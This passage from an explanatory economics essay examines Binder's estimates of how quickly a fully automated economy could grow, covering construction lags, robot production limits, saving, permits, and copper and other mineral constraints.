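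The economy that could grow this fast looks very different from today's. Machinery rises from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent of output, construction from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent, primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 per cent, and electronics from 1.1 to 6.4 per cent. Binder warns against taking these shares too literally, because prices would change a great deal. Still, a machinery sector sixteen times its present share is far outside anything in the data, and Leontief's success with steel is weak evidence that the recipes would hold in such an economy.

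Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to check whether the result held outside the United States. He excluded Ireland, where multinational companies report profits that inflate the country's output, and the United Kingdom, whose capital data seem faulty. The rates for the other sixteen run from 0.39 per year in Germany to 0.68 in France, with a mean of 0.54 and doubling times between 1.0 and 1.8 years. These data divide each economy into only 45 sectors and give a US rate of 0.54, compared with 0.61 in the detailed tables, so they probably understate the other countries' rates as well.

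The check is reassuring about the United States, but it also suggests how large the errors in the data are. German and French factories use much the same machinery, so French industry is unlikely to be able to copy itself 70 per cent faster than German industry. The gap more likely comes from differences in how each country's statisticians value old capital, or in the mix of industries within the same broad sector. China, the world's largest manufacturer, is missing because Binder could not find reliable data.

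### The cost of robots and computing

Binder finds that robots and computing have only a small effect on the growth rate in the table. He adds one sector that builds robot bodies and another that runs data centres. As there is no large robot industry to take data from, he approximates one with a mix of existing industries: 40 per cent machinery, 30 per cent electronics, 20 per cent motor vehicles and 10 per cent electrical equipment. A robot body costs $30,000. It works almost without a break and so replaces about four full-time workers, each of whom would cost $70,000 a year.

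Data centres do the office work and the computing that controls the robots. Binder assumes that replacing a worker takes 10¹⁵ calculations per second, the central figure from Carlsmith's 2020 study of the human brain. People work only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so the same hardware can do other workers' jobs the rest of the time. One server with eight AI chips can then replace 130 workers, and it costs about $425,000 including its share of the building, cooling and power supply. On these assumptions, robots make up only 1.4 per cent of the fast-growing economy's output and data centres 0.5 per cent.

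Binder also tests a case in which robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing a worker takes ten times as much computing. The growth rate then falls from 0.79 to 0.46 per year if plants run round the clock. If plants run as they do now, it falls from 0.56 to 0.33, a doubling time of 2.1 years. These figures leave out mining costs and construction lags. Even at these lower rates, the economy would double much faster than any economy does today.

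A factor of ten may not be enough for computing, though. The plausible range that Binder takes from Carlsmith covers four orders of magnitude, so if the central figure is in the middle, the top of the range is a hundred times higher. In Binder's model, the rental value of a server is about $140,000 a year, or roughly $1,100 for each worker it replaces. Ten times as much computing would cost $11,000 per worker, and a hundred times as much would cost about $108,000, more than the $70,000 the worker costs now. In that case, computing would be one of the largest costs in the economy, and growth would be far slower than in any of Binder's tables. Falling computing costs could prevent this, but then the growth rate would depend on technical progress after all.

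Some economists use a more flexible model in which extra workers can partly make up for a shortage of machines. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use the standard formula

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

where Y is output, L is the number of workers, human or AI, K is the stock of other capital and A is the level of technology. In this formula, doubling the number of workers without adding a single machine raises output by 62 per cent. In Binder's model, it would add nothing once every plant had enough workers.

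Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the computing for one AI worker costs about $15,000, and find that output would then grow by more than 30 per cent a year if people saved at least a fifth of it. They leave out the cost of robot bodies. If people saved everything, their formula would give growth of about 1.5 per year, well above Binder's range. If AI workers became free, the formula would set no limit on growth, whereas Binder's model gives 0.61 to 1.38 per year.

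Over a few years Binder's assumption is more realistic, because doubling the number of robots at a blast furnace does not raise its iron output by 62 per cent. Over a longer period, engineers could choose methods that use more labour and less equipment, and growth would be somewhat faster than he calculates. But the flexible formula describes economies in which the ratio of workers to machines changes slowly, and nobody has tested it with hundreds of workers for every machine.

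### Waiting for new factories

A factory under construction ties up steel and cement but makes nothing. To see how much a construction lag slows growth, let K be the capital that is already at work and k the amount of new capital that each unit of K makes in a year. If new capital could start work immediately, K would grow at the rate k. With a lag of L years, the capital that starts work today is what the economy began to build L years ago, when K was smaller:

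dK/dt = k × K(t − L)

In steady growth, K(t) is proportional to e^(gt). Putting this into both sides gives g × e^(gt) = k × e^(g(t − L)), and dividing by e^(gt) leaves

g = k × e^(−gL)

The growth rate appears on both sides of the equation, so the simplest way to solve it is to guess a value and correct it. With k = 0.8 and a lag of half a year, a guess of 0.8 for g makes the right side 0.54. Using 0.54 as the next guess gives 0.61, and repeating this step leads to 0.59 per year. With a lag of two years, the result is 0.38 per year. The doubling time is ten months without a lag, 14 months with a lag of half a year and 22 months with a lag of two years.

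In the last case, the economy doubles in less time than it takes to finish a factory, which is possible because slightly more factories are under construction than in operation. Lags reduce the benefit of better machines. If k doubled to 1.6, the growth rate would double without a lag, but with a two-year lag it would rise only from 0.38 to 0.54.

Economists have long studied this equation, though at much lower growth rates. *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025), a survey of the mathematics, traces the fixed delay to a 1935 article by Michał Kalecki. *Endogenous growth and time-to-build* (Bambi, 2008) proves that such an economy has exactly one steady growth path and approaches it in waves. If builders start few factories one year, output is weak when those factories would have opened, and builders then start fewer new ones. A machine industry that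 had lost part of its plant would probably go through such waves before settling at a steady rate.

Binder's full model has separate lags for structures and equipment. Each makes up about half of the capital, so a lag in only one slows growth less than a lag in both. A half-year lag for structures alone lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.68 per year, while a half-year lag for both lowers it to 0.58, almost the same as in the simple equation. In the slowest case he shows, structures take two years and equipment six months, and growth is still 0.46 per year. For his main result he assumes six months for structures and one month for equipment, which lowers the rate from 0.70 to 0.59. The match with the simple equation at k = 0.8 is a coincidence.

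Binder assumes a lag of six months, although a typical factory takes one to two years to build. Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days, but installing a facility takes about two years on average, according to a study of American companies cited in the 2025 survey. Binder uses a shorter lag because builders add materials throughout the project. Concrete from the first week sits unused for the whole construction period, while wiring from the last week is in use almost immediately, so the average lag is about half the construction time. This approximation is close. For a building that uses its materials at an even pace over one year, with k = 0.8, the exact growth rate is ln(1 + 0.8), or 0.588, while a single lag of half a year gives 0.594.

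Whether builders use materials at an even pace is less clear. Bambi, Di Girolami and colleagues (2016), in *Generically Distributed Investments on Flexible Projects and Endogenous Growth*, compare otherwise similar economies in which projects take two years. After a century, an economy that spends most of the money near the end of each project is 37 per cent richer than one that commits it all at the start. They cite one study that found companies spent 70 per cent of the money in the first half of a one-year project, and others that found companies spent little until construction began. At 70 per cent, the average lag would be about 60 per cent of the construction time instead of half, which would make little difference to Binder's result. The length of construction matters more. A two-year construction period means a one-year lag for structures, which would reduce the rate from 0.79 to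 0.60 with no equipment lag and before any mining costs.

Erdil and Besiroglu also allow for delays, and say that a delay of a few years brings only "a minor reduction in the predicted growth rate". That is too optimistic for an economy that grows this fast. In their model, part of each investment becomes productive early and part much later. With k = 0.8 and an average delay of two years, the growth rate is about 0.43 per year, little more than half the rate without a delay. Growth would still be rapid, but delays could easily add six months or a year to the doubling time.

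### How reliable the calculation is

Binder's series is not peer reviewed. He writes that AI helped heavily with the appendices, which contain the method and the country comparison, and that they are less polished than the main text. In May 2026 he revised his assumptions about robots and computing, which lowered the growth rates moderately. The equation is standard, and the lag results agree with the simple equation above, so errors are more likely in the data and assumptions than in the mathematics.

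The agreement between Binder and Forethought on about one year is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two results have a common origin. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and a colleague for suggesting the factory estimate to them. Binder also cites a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson. As Erdil and Besiroglu describe it, growth in Hanson's model rises from 4.3 per cent a year to around 40 per cent, which would double output in about two years. That rate comes from how fast computers improve, so it isn't an estimate of how quickly factories can make more factories.

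Binder's growth rates may be too high because the official figures he uses give the net value of capital, after subtracting depreciation. A ten-year-old press may have lost most of its value and still stamp as many parts as a new one. If a sector's machines have on average lost half their value but work at full speed, a new plant with the same output costs twice as much as the figures suggest. A fast-growing industry would consist almost entirely of new machines and would have to make them all at full cost. There is also an error in the other direction, because some of the depreciation in the figures occurs when better models appear, which would not happen in an economy with fixed technology. Without data on the machines' ages and how well they work, it isn't clear how far the two errors cancel out.

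Averages across sectors could also hide obstacles, as Binder accepts for chips. The capital data cover only about 70 broad industries, so Binder gives each of the 398 sectors its industry's average. This treats a chip plant as needing no more capital for each dollar of output than the electronics industry as a whole. Binder also treats the United States as a closed economy, in effect assuming that domestic plants could make the machines American industry now imports with the same equipment they use for similar goods. The result therefore assumes full closure, including closure in advanced chips, which no country has today.

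The estimate assumes that production methods stay fixed, which probably makes it too low. American factories in 2017 relied on human workers, who needed light, breaks and safe access to the machines, and engineers would design a robot factory differently. Binder describes his figure as a conservative lower bound for anyone who expects AI to improve technology as well as replace workers. But the figure could be too high if robots need far more repair or computing than he assumes.

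Full automation is the assumption that matters most. A reader commenting on Moorhouse's (2026) podcast interview with Binder thought Binder's analyses showed that an industrial explosion is possible but gave very little indication of how likely it is. This is a fair description of what an input-output table can do. Binder writes that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen. He accepts that they may be right, but says this is a claim about technology, not economics.

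## From today's economy to the first doubling

Binder's growth rate of 0.59 per year applies to an economy that already makes goods in the right proportions for growth, and no existing economy does. The United States makes far too little machinery and metal, and its many hospitals, shops and houses are of little use for building a steelworks. Even if machines could do every job tomorrow, they would spend the first few years mostly making equipment for making more equipment.

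### A small automated industry in a large economy

Binder has also modelled this transition. He begins with a simplified case in which investors set up a fully automated industry next to the ordinary economy. Each year they put a fixed share of national output into it, and the new industry reinvests everything it makes. Its capital K then grows as

dK/dt = gK + sY

where g is the growth rate of the automated industry, Y is the yearly output of the ordinary economy, which stays constant, and s is the share that investors divert. Suppose the new industry starts from nothing and needs v dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output. It then matches the ordinary economy, and so doubles total output, after

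T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gv/s)

years. Americans now put about 13 per cent of national output into private structures, equipment and housing, so s can hardly be higher than that. With s at 0.13, g at 0.59 and v at 3, the first doubling takes 4.5 years. If investors diverted only 0.1 per cent of output, it would take 12.7 years. Binder's own figures for these two levels of investment are about five and about twelve years.

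The size of the initial investment matters little, because compounding growth makes up for a small start. Halving s delays the doubling by about 1.1 years, compared with about 2.5 years for halving g. The formula assumes that investors can always buy what they need, but so few machine tools are for sale that they might not be able to.

### A planner with 71 sectors

Binder's fuller model covers 71 sectors of the American economy. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much of each sector's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. No sector can produce more than its installed capacity allows. New capacity must be built from the output left after industry has used its materials, replaced its worn-out capital and supplied consumers. Consumption and net exports stay at today's levels.

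According to the turnpike theorem in economics, the best plan over a long enough period is to move quickly to the fastest-growing mix of sectors, stay there, and switch to the desired goods only near the end. What the planner ultimately wants to produce hardly matters until then. Similarly, a driver on a long journey heads for the motorway first, even if it is out of the way, and leaves it near the destination.

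Sectors grow at different speeds, so Binder measures the economy's size by the output of utilities, mainly electricity. Everything takes energy to make, and utilities expand more slowly than the other sectors that growth depends on. The table shows how many years utilities need to reach two, four and eight times today's output if new plant starts operating immediately.

| How plants run | Maximum growth rate (per year) | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
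|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now, with free labour | 0.57 | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| As they do now, with the cost of robots and computing | 0.53 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Round the clock, with the cost of robots and computing | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

In the bottom row, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, the second 1.4 and the third 1.1, which is close to the doubling time at the maximum rate. Machinery and metals double within months because the country now makes little of them compared with what rapid growth requires. Electricity is already a large industry with less slack, and power stations need a lot of capital.

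The 2.4-year figure is a best case because it is based on plants running round the clock from the first day. There would be hardly any robots then, so people would have to work many of the extra shifts. Binder thinks it plausible that factories would employ more people during the boom. He also expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and builders, which would at first make physical goods more expensive.

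Binder estimates that an average construction lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years would lengthen the first doubling from 2.4 to about 4 years. The delays probably add up because the planner must build machine works before turbine factories, and turbine factories before power stations.

Consumers would also want part of the growing output. If they get half of it and the lag is half a year, utilities double in 4.3 years and double again 2.3 years later. If they get 70 per cent and the lag is a year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years and the second is still incomplete after ten years. Investing more than about 70 per cent of output brings no further gain, because the machinery sectors can't physically expand any faster. Binder concludes that four to five years is the most plausible range for the first doubling.

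Stripping existing buildings and machines for reuse would save a few months at most. The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but most of them are in use, and much of what a fast-growing economy would not need is housing.

A real economy has no planner, so companies would not know how many turbines or how much copper others were about to order, and they would build too much of some things and too little of others. Investors might also hesitate at first, and builders would need time to learn automated construction. But industry would probably have partly shifted towards automation and machine-building before machines could do the last human jobs. Binder mentions the early delays and the head start but models neither. His four to five years is a reasonable estimate for a determined and well-coordinated effort, but ordinary markets would probably take longer.

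### How many robots companies could build

Binder's model has more than 20 million robots after about four years. He compares this with *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study from the research institute Epoch AI that looks at factories and parts suppliers instead of input-output tables. It estimates how quickly companies with human managers and workers could expand if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. It largely leaves out robots that build robots, so it describes the years before a self-replicating industry exists.

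| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |

The humanoid trend is a poor guide to the future, because current numbers are tiny and most buyers want the machines for research or marketing. If the trend continued to 2031, it would give about 75 million humanoids a year. It is still some evidence of what is possible, because makers have so far invested little in automated production lines and could do so once humanoids become more useful.

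Denain and Rivière estimate the effect of a sudden rise in demand mainly from wars. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year during it. Growth in Soviet tank output rose from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold a year. In the cases they consider most comparable, the yearly growth multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Output of four-legged robots now grows about 2.3-fold a year, so the same boost would raise growth to between 3.2-fold and 5.1-fold a year, or about two doublings a year. For mature types of robot, such as arms and drones, they expect a doubling every 10 to 16 months.

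Other cases fall outside that range. For the small drones used in Ukraine, the multiple rose only from 1.11 to 1.32. American synthetic rubber production went from barely growing to growing 4.65-fold a year, but it started from almost nothing and still took four years to become an industry. Wars are also unusual because a government can order car factories to make tanks. On the other hand, robots that could replace manual workers would be worth far more to their makers than any of these products.

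Precision gearboxes would probably run out first. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, and a gearbox trades speed for force so a small motor can lift a heavy limb. The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's parts list has six planetary gearboxes, for joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal ones, which are common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal gearboxes a year. If no other industry bought any, that would be enough for 500,000 humanoids, about 30 times the 2025 output.

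More gearboxes would not help for long unless suppliers of other parts expanded too. On the same assumption, current supplies of force and position sensors would be enough for 1.25 million humanoids a year, roller screws for 1.5 million and servo motors for 4.5 million. Denain and Rivière think the public data probably understate the capacity for these parts. They are fairly optimistic about gearboxes, which need micrometre precision but no clean rooms. They regard a fourfold increase by 2030 as a reasonable minimum, and 10- to 30-fold as plausible if demand surges. Designs with very dexterous hands would use more of these parts. Tesla's current Optimus robot has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers followed, the number of gearboxes per humanoid could triple or more.

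New factories also take time to build. With unlimited funding, Chinese builders could finish a robot factory in six to nine months, although ten to twelve is more usual. In most Western countries it takes two years or more, but converting an existing car plant can take as little as six months. To make 10 million humanoids a year, companies would need about 10 square kilometres of factory floor, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. They would need about 40,000 construction workers to build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them, a small workforce by car industry standards.

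Denain and Rivière imagine that demand surges at the end of 2027. They think that by the end of 2030 companies could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year, that 5 to 10 million is plausible, and that more than 15 million would require unusual luck. If each robot did the work of four full-time employees, as Binder assumes, making 10 million a year would add the labour of 40 million people annually, about a quarter of the American workforce. This supports Binder's view that robots would not be the scarcest item for long, but not the hundreds of millions of robots that his model has by the eighth year, because those depend on mines and power stations expanding at the same pace.

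### When some jobs still need people

Binder's timetable begins with full automation. Many economists who expect slow growth think some tasks will continue to need people, and that these "weak links" will hold back everything else. For example, a robot factory with free labour still makes nothing while it is waiting for a human technician.

In their review of the field, Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe a model of this kind by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Production takes many tasks, and more of one is a poor replacement for another. Machines can do a share b of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. When machines are plentiful, people work only on the remaining tasks, and this multiplies the effectiveness of their labour by

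B = (1 − b)^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

where ρ is a negative number that is further below zero the worse the tasks are at replacing one another. With ρ at −1, B equals 1/(1 − b)². If companies automate 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, B then grows by about 2 per cent a year, and in the long run so does output. That is roughly how fast rich countries have grown since the Industrial Revolution. Automation could continue for centuries in this way without any explosion, as long as some tasks always remained for people.

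Binder replies that workers replaced by machines can move to the tasks that machines can't do. If one task in 20 still needs people, production can grow 20-fold before it runs out of workers, and he expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then. The arithmetic is right even if every product needs all tasks in fixed proportions, but production can grow only fivefold if one task in five needs people, and can only double if half of them do. The freed workers must also have the right skills and be in the right place, and an accountant who loses their job can't be repairing lithography machines a month later. On Binder's fastest schedule, 20-fold growth would take about six years, which may not be long enough for engineers to automate the tasks they couldn't automate before.

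People also keep inventing new kinds of work, as when software created jobs for web developers. Trammell and Korinek accept that this could put full automation further away than a list of today's tasks suggests. But they argue that people have a finite set of physical and mental abilities, so machines with all of them could do the new jobs too.

### What separates the forecasts

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, made one of the best-known low estimates. In Binder's summary, Acemoglu expects AI to add about 1 per cent to American output over a decade, because he essentially assumes that AI will stay at its 2023 abilities. Partial automation easily produces a figure of that size. If AI takes over tasks that make up 5 per cent of costs and does them for 20 per cent less, total costs fall by 1 per cent.

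The assumption about AI's abilities already looks too low. Binder notes that by August 2026 researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. But more capable AI isn't enough by itself to produce explosive growth in a calculation like Acemoglu's. Suppose AI took over tasks that make up 30 per cent of costs and halved the cost of each. Total costs would fall by 15 per cent, which over a decade would add less than 2 percentage points to yearly growth. For output to double every year or two, machines must be able to expand production without more workers.

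Trammell and Korinek express this difference through the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace labour with capital. If it is below 1, a shortage of workers eventually limits output, however many machines there are. Above 1, machines can drive growth on their own. Consider an economy with output

Y = (0.5K^ρ + 0.5L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). K and L both start at 1, and then the number of machines rises a thousandfold while the number of workers stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, output does not quite double. With an elasticity of 2, it rises 266-fold, and if machines can replace people perfectly, about 500-fold.

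Most studies find that the elasticity today is no higher than 1. Economists who project it forward get slow growth, while Binder assumes in effect that AI will make machines perfect substitutes for labor. In September 2025, Trammell and Korinek found almost no sign of such a shift. Growth was not accelerating, and the supply chains for robots and computer equipment showed little evidence of a boom in machines that make machines. They point out that economic statistics would give little warning if AI first automated research and then quickly automated everything else. But that also means today's statistics can't do much to support the fast forecast.

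Machines might need to replace people only in making capital goods, such as steel and robots. Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which machines copy themselves without human help but workers are still needed to make consumer goods. If capital contributes a third of the value of consumer goods, roughly its share of output today, and the stock of machines grows at 0.59 per year, consumption grows at about 0.2 per year. If capital were a worse substitute for labour than in this example, consumption could grow as slowly as it does now while the stock of machines doubled every 14 months. A forecast of slow consumption growth is therefore compatible with fast growth in heavy industry.

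### Who saves, and who buys

If people consumed most of the output of an automated economy, it would grow far more slowly than its maximum rate. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates the effect with a standard formula, named after the economist Frank Ramsey, for how fast an economy grows if people divide its output sensibly between present and future consumption:

growth = (g − δ)/η

Here g is the maximum growth rate, and δ is the rate at which people discount the future because they are impatient or may not live to enjoy it. η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people become richer. When η is 1, doubling a rich person's consumption is worth as much as doubling a poor person's, and when η is 2, it is worth much less.

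In Binder's illustration, the maximum rate of 0.59 falls to 0.32 per year, a doubling time of 2.2 years. Setting δ to 0.10 and η to 1.5 gives almost exactly that result. Most estimates of η lie between 1 and 2, which give doubling times of 1.4 and 2.8 years with the same δ.

When the economy grows at 0.32 per year, people reinvest a little over half of what it makes beyond its upkeep, far more than they do now. If they reinvested only a fifth, growth would be about 0.12 per year and the doubling time about six years. In a separate essay, Binder writes that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. This implies a maximum growth rate of about 0.83 per year, well above the 0.59 he gets with poorer ores and construction lags. Half of 0.59 gives a doubling time of 28 months, or slightly less because lags do less harm when growth is slower.

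Nobody knows how much people would save in such an economy. According to Trammell and Korinek, saving could rise because income would shift from workers to owners of capital, who tend to save more. It could also fall if retired people, who have less reason to put off spending, held most of the capital. Binder expects saving to be high, partly because of rivalry between companies and between states. But the formula describes a single planner who values future consumption consistently, and Binder doubts that any standard model of saving is reliable here.

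Reinvestment would also create enough demand for the extra output at first, because factory owners would buy machines from one another. Eventually, though, people would have to want the consumer goods. Binder calculates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so unmet needs could absorb more than three doublings. It is less certain that the people with those needs could pay. If machines replace workers, the share of income that goes to wages would fall towards zero, and people without capital would depend on transfers from its owners or from governments. Without such transfers, the economy could still grow quickly by building machines for owners of capital, but everyone else would benefit little.

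### Permits and land

Governments could slow an industrial boom by treating new factories as they do now. Chinese and Western builders can use much the same cranes and concrete, so permits and contracts probably explain a good part of the difference between construction times of nine months and two years. A two-year project means an average lag of about one year. If half of output is invested, the first doubling in Binder's model takes 5.8 years with that lag and 4.3 years with a half-year lag.

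Waiting for a permit does less harm than slow construction, because the steel and concrete can be used elsewhere in the meantime. Companies can also apply years ahead, though nobody would have a stock of approved sites at the start of a boom. A fixed limit on approvals would be much more serious. If the authorities allowed the same number of new power stations every year, generating capacity would grow linearly rather than exponentially.

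Binder accepts that regulation will slow deployment but doubts that it can stop it, because a strict state or country would lose the factories and their profits to its neighbours. This argument is more convincing about total bans than about delays. If all the major industrial countries took two years to approve a power station, a company would gain nothing by moving from one to another.

Trammell and Korinek model land as a resource in fixed supply. Land and other natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income today. If that share stayed at 5 per cent, output would be proportional to K^0.95, and with a fixed saving rate the growth rate of capital would fall in proportion to K^(−0.05). Growth would be 10 per cent slower than at the start after an eightfold increase in capital, and 29 per cent slower after a thousandfold increase. These effects are small, but the model assumes that producers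 can use each hectare ever more intensively. If they couldn't, limited land would eventually stop growth, though Trammell and Korinek don't expect this in the foreseeable future.

### Possible and likely

When Vasco Grilo shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, he objected that Binder shows rapid growth is possible but not how likely it is. This objection applies even more to the transition than to the maximum growth rate. The maximum rate follows from production data if we assume full automation, but the first doubling also depends on how much people save, how long they take to build and what their governments allow. Binder chooses values for these instead of predicting them.

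Trammell and Korinek give one reason to expect rapid growth eventually. If it is possible at any cost to build machines that can do all human work, and wages keep rising, the machines will at some point become cheaper than the workers. This argument doesn't require a sudden breakthrough in AI, but it gives no date, and it assumes that such machines are possible and that wages will keep rising until then. Binder's model gives a schedule but not the probabilities needed to turn it into a forecast. Those are the probability of full automation by a given year and, after that, the probability that people choose to invest heavily and governments let them build.

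## Raw materials and the size industry could reach

Binder's main figure of 0.59 per year accounts for scarcity only by doubling the capital that mines, wells and fuel suppliers need. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly deposits get worse as industry grows and how large it eventually becomes. For any single company or country, it also depends on who controls the deposits.

### Buying ore and owning the mine

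Suppose a robot industry makes 100 machines a year, sells 20 to pay other companies for ore, fuel and electricity, and uses the other 80 to expand. If its own demand doubles the price of those inputs, it has to sell 40 machines to buy the same inputs and can reinvest only 60, so it grows at three-quarters of its earlier rate. At five times the original price, it has to sell everything it makes and stops growing. Its growth also depends on finding buyers for its machines.

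An industry that runs its own mines, wells and power stations gets its ore using excavators and mills that it makes itself. Binder writes that such an autonomous sector would need no labour or inputs from the rest of the economy. The market price of ore would no longer limit its growth, and it would not have to make anything that people want to buy. A commenter on Binder's series compared it to a player who builds automatic factories on an alien planet and can double their number whether or not the native animals want the product.

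As deposits get poorer, a self-replicating industry has to put more of its machines into mining, which leaves fewer to build other machines. It can expand its own mines as fast as its factories, but outside suppliers may expand slowly or refuse to sell. According to the US Geological Survey, China is still a major source for 14 of the 33 critical minerals for which the United States depends most on imports. China also restricts exports of 14 minerals to the United States. A robot industry that owned every mine in America would still have to buy some of these minerals or do without them.

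When a company buys a mine or outbids another for copper, it gets a larger share of a fixed amount of metal. High prices can therefore stop one company's growth while others keep growing, but depletion slows all of them.

### From exponential growth to an S-curve

An industry that controls its inputs can grow exponentially until something runs short. A simple way to describe the slowdown is to multiply the growth rate by the share of a maximum size, M, that is still unused:

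dK/dt = gK × (1 − K/M)

When the stock of machines K is tiny compared with M, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential. As K approaches M, growth falls towards zero. Plotted over time, the stock follows an S-shaped curve:

K(t) = M/(1 + (M/K(0) − 1) × e^(−gt))

The table shows an industry that starts at size 1 and grows at 0.59 per year, first without a limit and then with a maximum size of 1,000.

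| Years | No limit | Maximum of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 | 19 |
| 10 | 365 | 268 |
| 12 | 1,190 | 543 |
| 15 | 7,000 | 875 |
| 20 | 133,000 | 993 |

After five years, nobody could tell from the industry's size whether its growth had a limit. The industry would reach half its maximum size after 11.7 years, or 3.9 years later if the maximum were ten times higher. Even a large error in estimating the limit therefore has little effect on when growth is predicted to slow, although it greatly changes the predicted final size.

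Real resources would not slow growth so smoothly. Recyclers can recover copper from old machines, so a shortage of copper limits how many machines can exist at one time. Burning oil uses it up, so an industry that depended on it would shrink when the oil ran out instead of levelling off. Sunlight will not run out on any relevant timescale, but only a limited amount arrives each day.

### Copper and poorer ores

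The cost of mining a metal depends largely on the ore's grade, the share of the ore that is metal. Around 1900, copper miners typically worked ore that was 2 per cent copper, so they dug up 50 tonnes of ore for each tonne of metal. The average grade is now about 0.5 per cent, so they dig up 200 tonnes. Mills crush the ore and separate out a concentrate that is about 30 per cent copper, and smelters turn the concentrate into metal. Poorer ore makes mining and milling more expensive, but not smelting.

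*The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that halving the ore grade doubles the capital a mine needs per tonne of metal. It cites two studies of energy use that support this as a middle estimate. One, covering 34 metals, found that energy use, including smelting, rose more slowly than this as grades fell. The other looked only at mining and milling and found a steeper rise, because mills have to grind poor ores more finely.

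To estimate how far ore grades would fall, Binder assumes that nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the world's capital would take another 800 million tonnes. The table's figures for extra copper in the two larger economies are calculated the same way, and its ore grades and capital needs come from Binder.

| Size of economy | Extra copper (million tonnes) | Grade of the poorest ore in use | Capital per tonne, compared with today |
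|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 800 | 0.37% | 1.4 times |
| 5 times | 3,200 | 0.25% | 2.0 times |
| 10 times | 7,200 | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

Copper reserves, the deposits that companies could mine profitably now, total 980 million tonnes, according to the US Geological Survey's 2026 mineral data as cited by Binder. Doubling the economy would use up most of them. Geologists have identified about 2,100 million tonnes in all, so an economy five times today's size would need deposits that nobody has found. Even with undiscovered deposits, the estimated total is only 5,000 to 6,000 million tonnes, too little for an economy ten times today's size that uses copper as ours does.

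The figure of 3.3 for the tenfold economy is therefore probably too low. A grade of 0.15 per cent is also below Binder's practical minimum of 0.2 per cent for ordinary milling, and he accepts that his extrapolation probably breaks down at this point.

The mineralogical barrier lies just below that grade, at about 0.1 per cent. Brian Skinner argued in 1976 that scarce metals such as copper occur in two different forms. In ore, copper forms grains of its own minerals, which a mill can free by crushing the rock and then float off. In ordinary rock, single copper atoms replace other atoms inside silicate crystals, and a plant would have to break down the whole rock chemically to extract them. By his argument there is little copper in between, so miners who had exhausted the ores would suddenly need an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy per tonne of copper.

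Falling ore grades already affect copper mines. In Chile, the average grade fell by 25 per cent between 2003 and 2013 and energy use rose by 46 per cent, though some of that increase may reflect higher output. USGS's *Copper* (2026) reports that lower grades affected production at several American mines in 2025.

A self-replicating industry would face these problems much sooner. The world's mines produce about 23 million tonnes of copper a year, which adds about 3 per cent to the amount in use. At a growth rate of 0.59 per year, mines would have to produce about 20 times as much relative to the amount in use. Binder's model includes the capital for that much mining, so the speed alone doesn't make his calculation wrong. But ore grades would fall as much in a few years as they otherwise would in several decades.

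Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical equipment. It conducts 61 per cent as well as copper for the same thickness but is only a third as dense, so an aluminium cable that carries the same current needs about 1.6 times the cross-section but weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use it. Motors and transformers with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times larger, which is acceptable for most industrial machines but less convenient in a robot's arm.

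Replacing copper with aluminium would take a lot of electricity, but not a prohibitive amount. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours. Replacing 800 million tonnes of copper would take about 400 million tonnes of aluminium, and smelting that much would use about 6,000 terawatt-hours, less than a month of the world's current energy use. Copper therefore limits the size of industry much less than one would expect from its reserves.

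### Iron, aluminium, nickel and magnets

A machine economy would be mostly steel by mass, and iron ore is plentiful. The table gives Binder's estimates of how much more capital mines would need per tonne of metal.

| Metal | Reserves in years of current output | 2 times today's economy | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 76 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Aluminium | 64 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
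| Lithium | 125 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Nickel | 35 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium (a rare earth) | over 230 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Neither iron nor aluminium has a mineralogical barrier. Iron ores contain between 30 and 65 per cent iron, so the poorest still have about half as much as the richest. Aluminium makes up 8 per cent of the Earth's crust, and smelters could use common clays if they ran out of bauxite, the usual ore.

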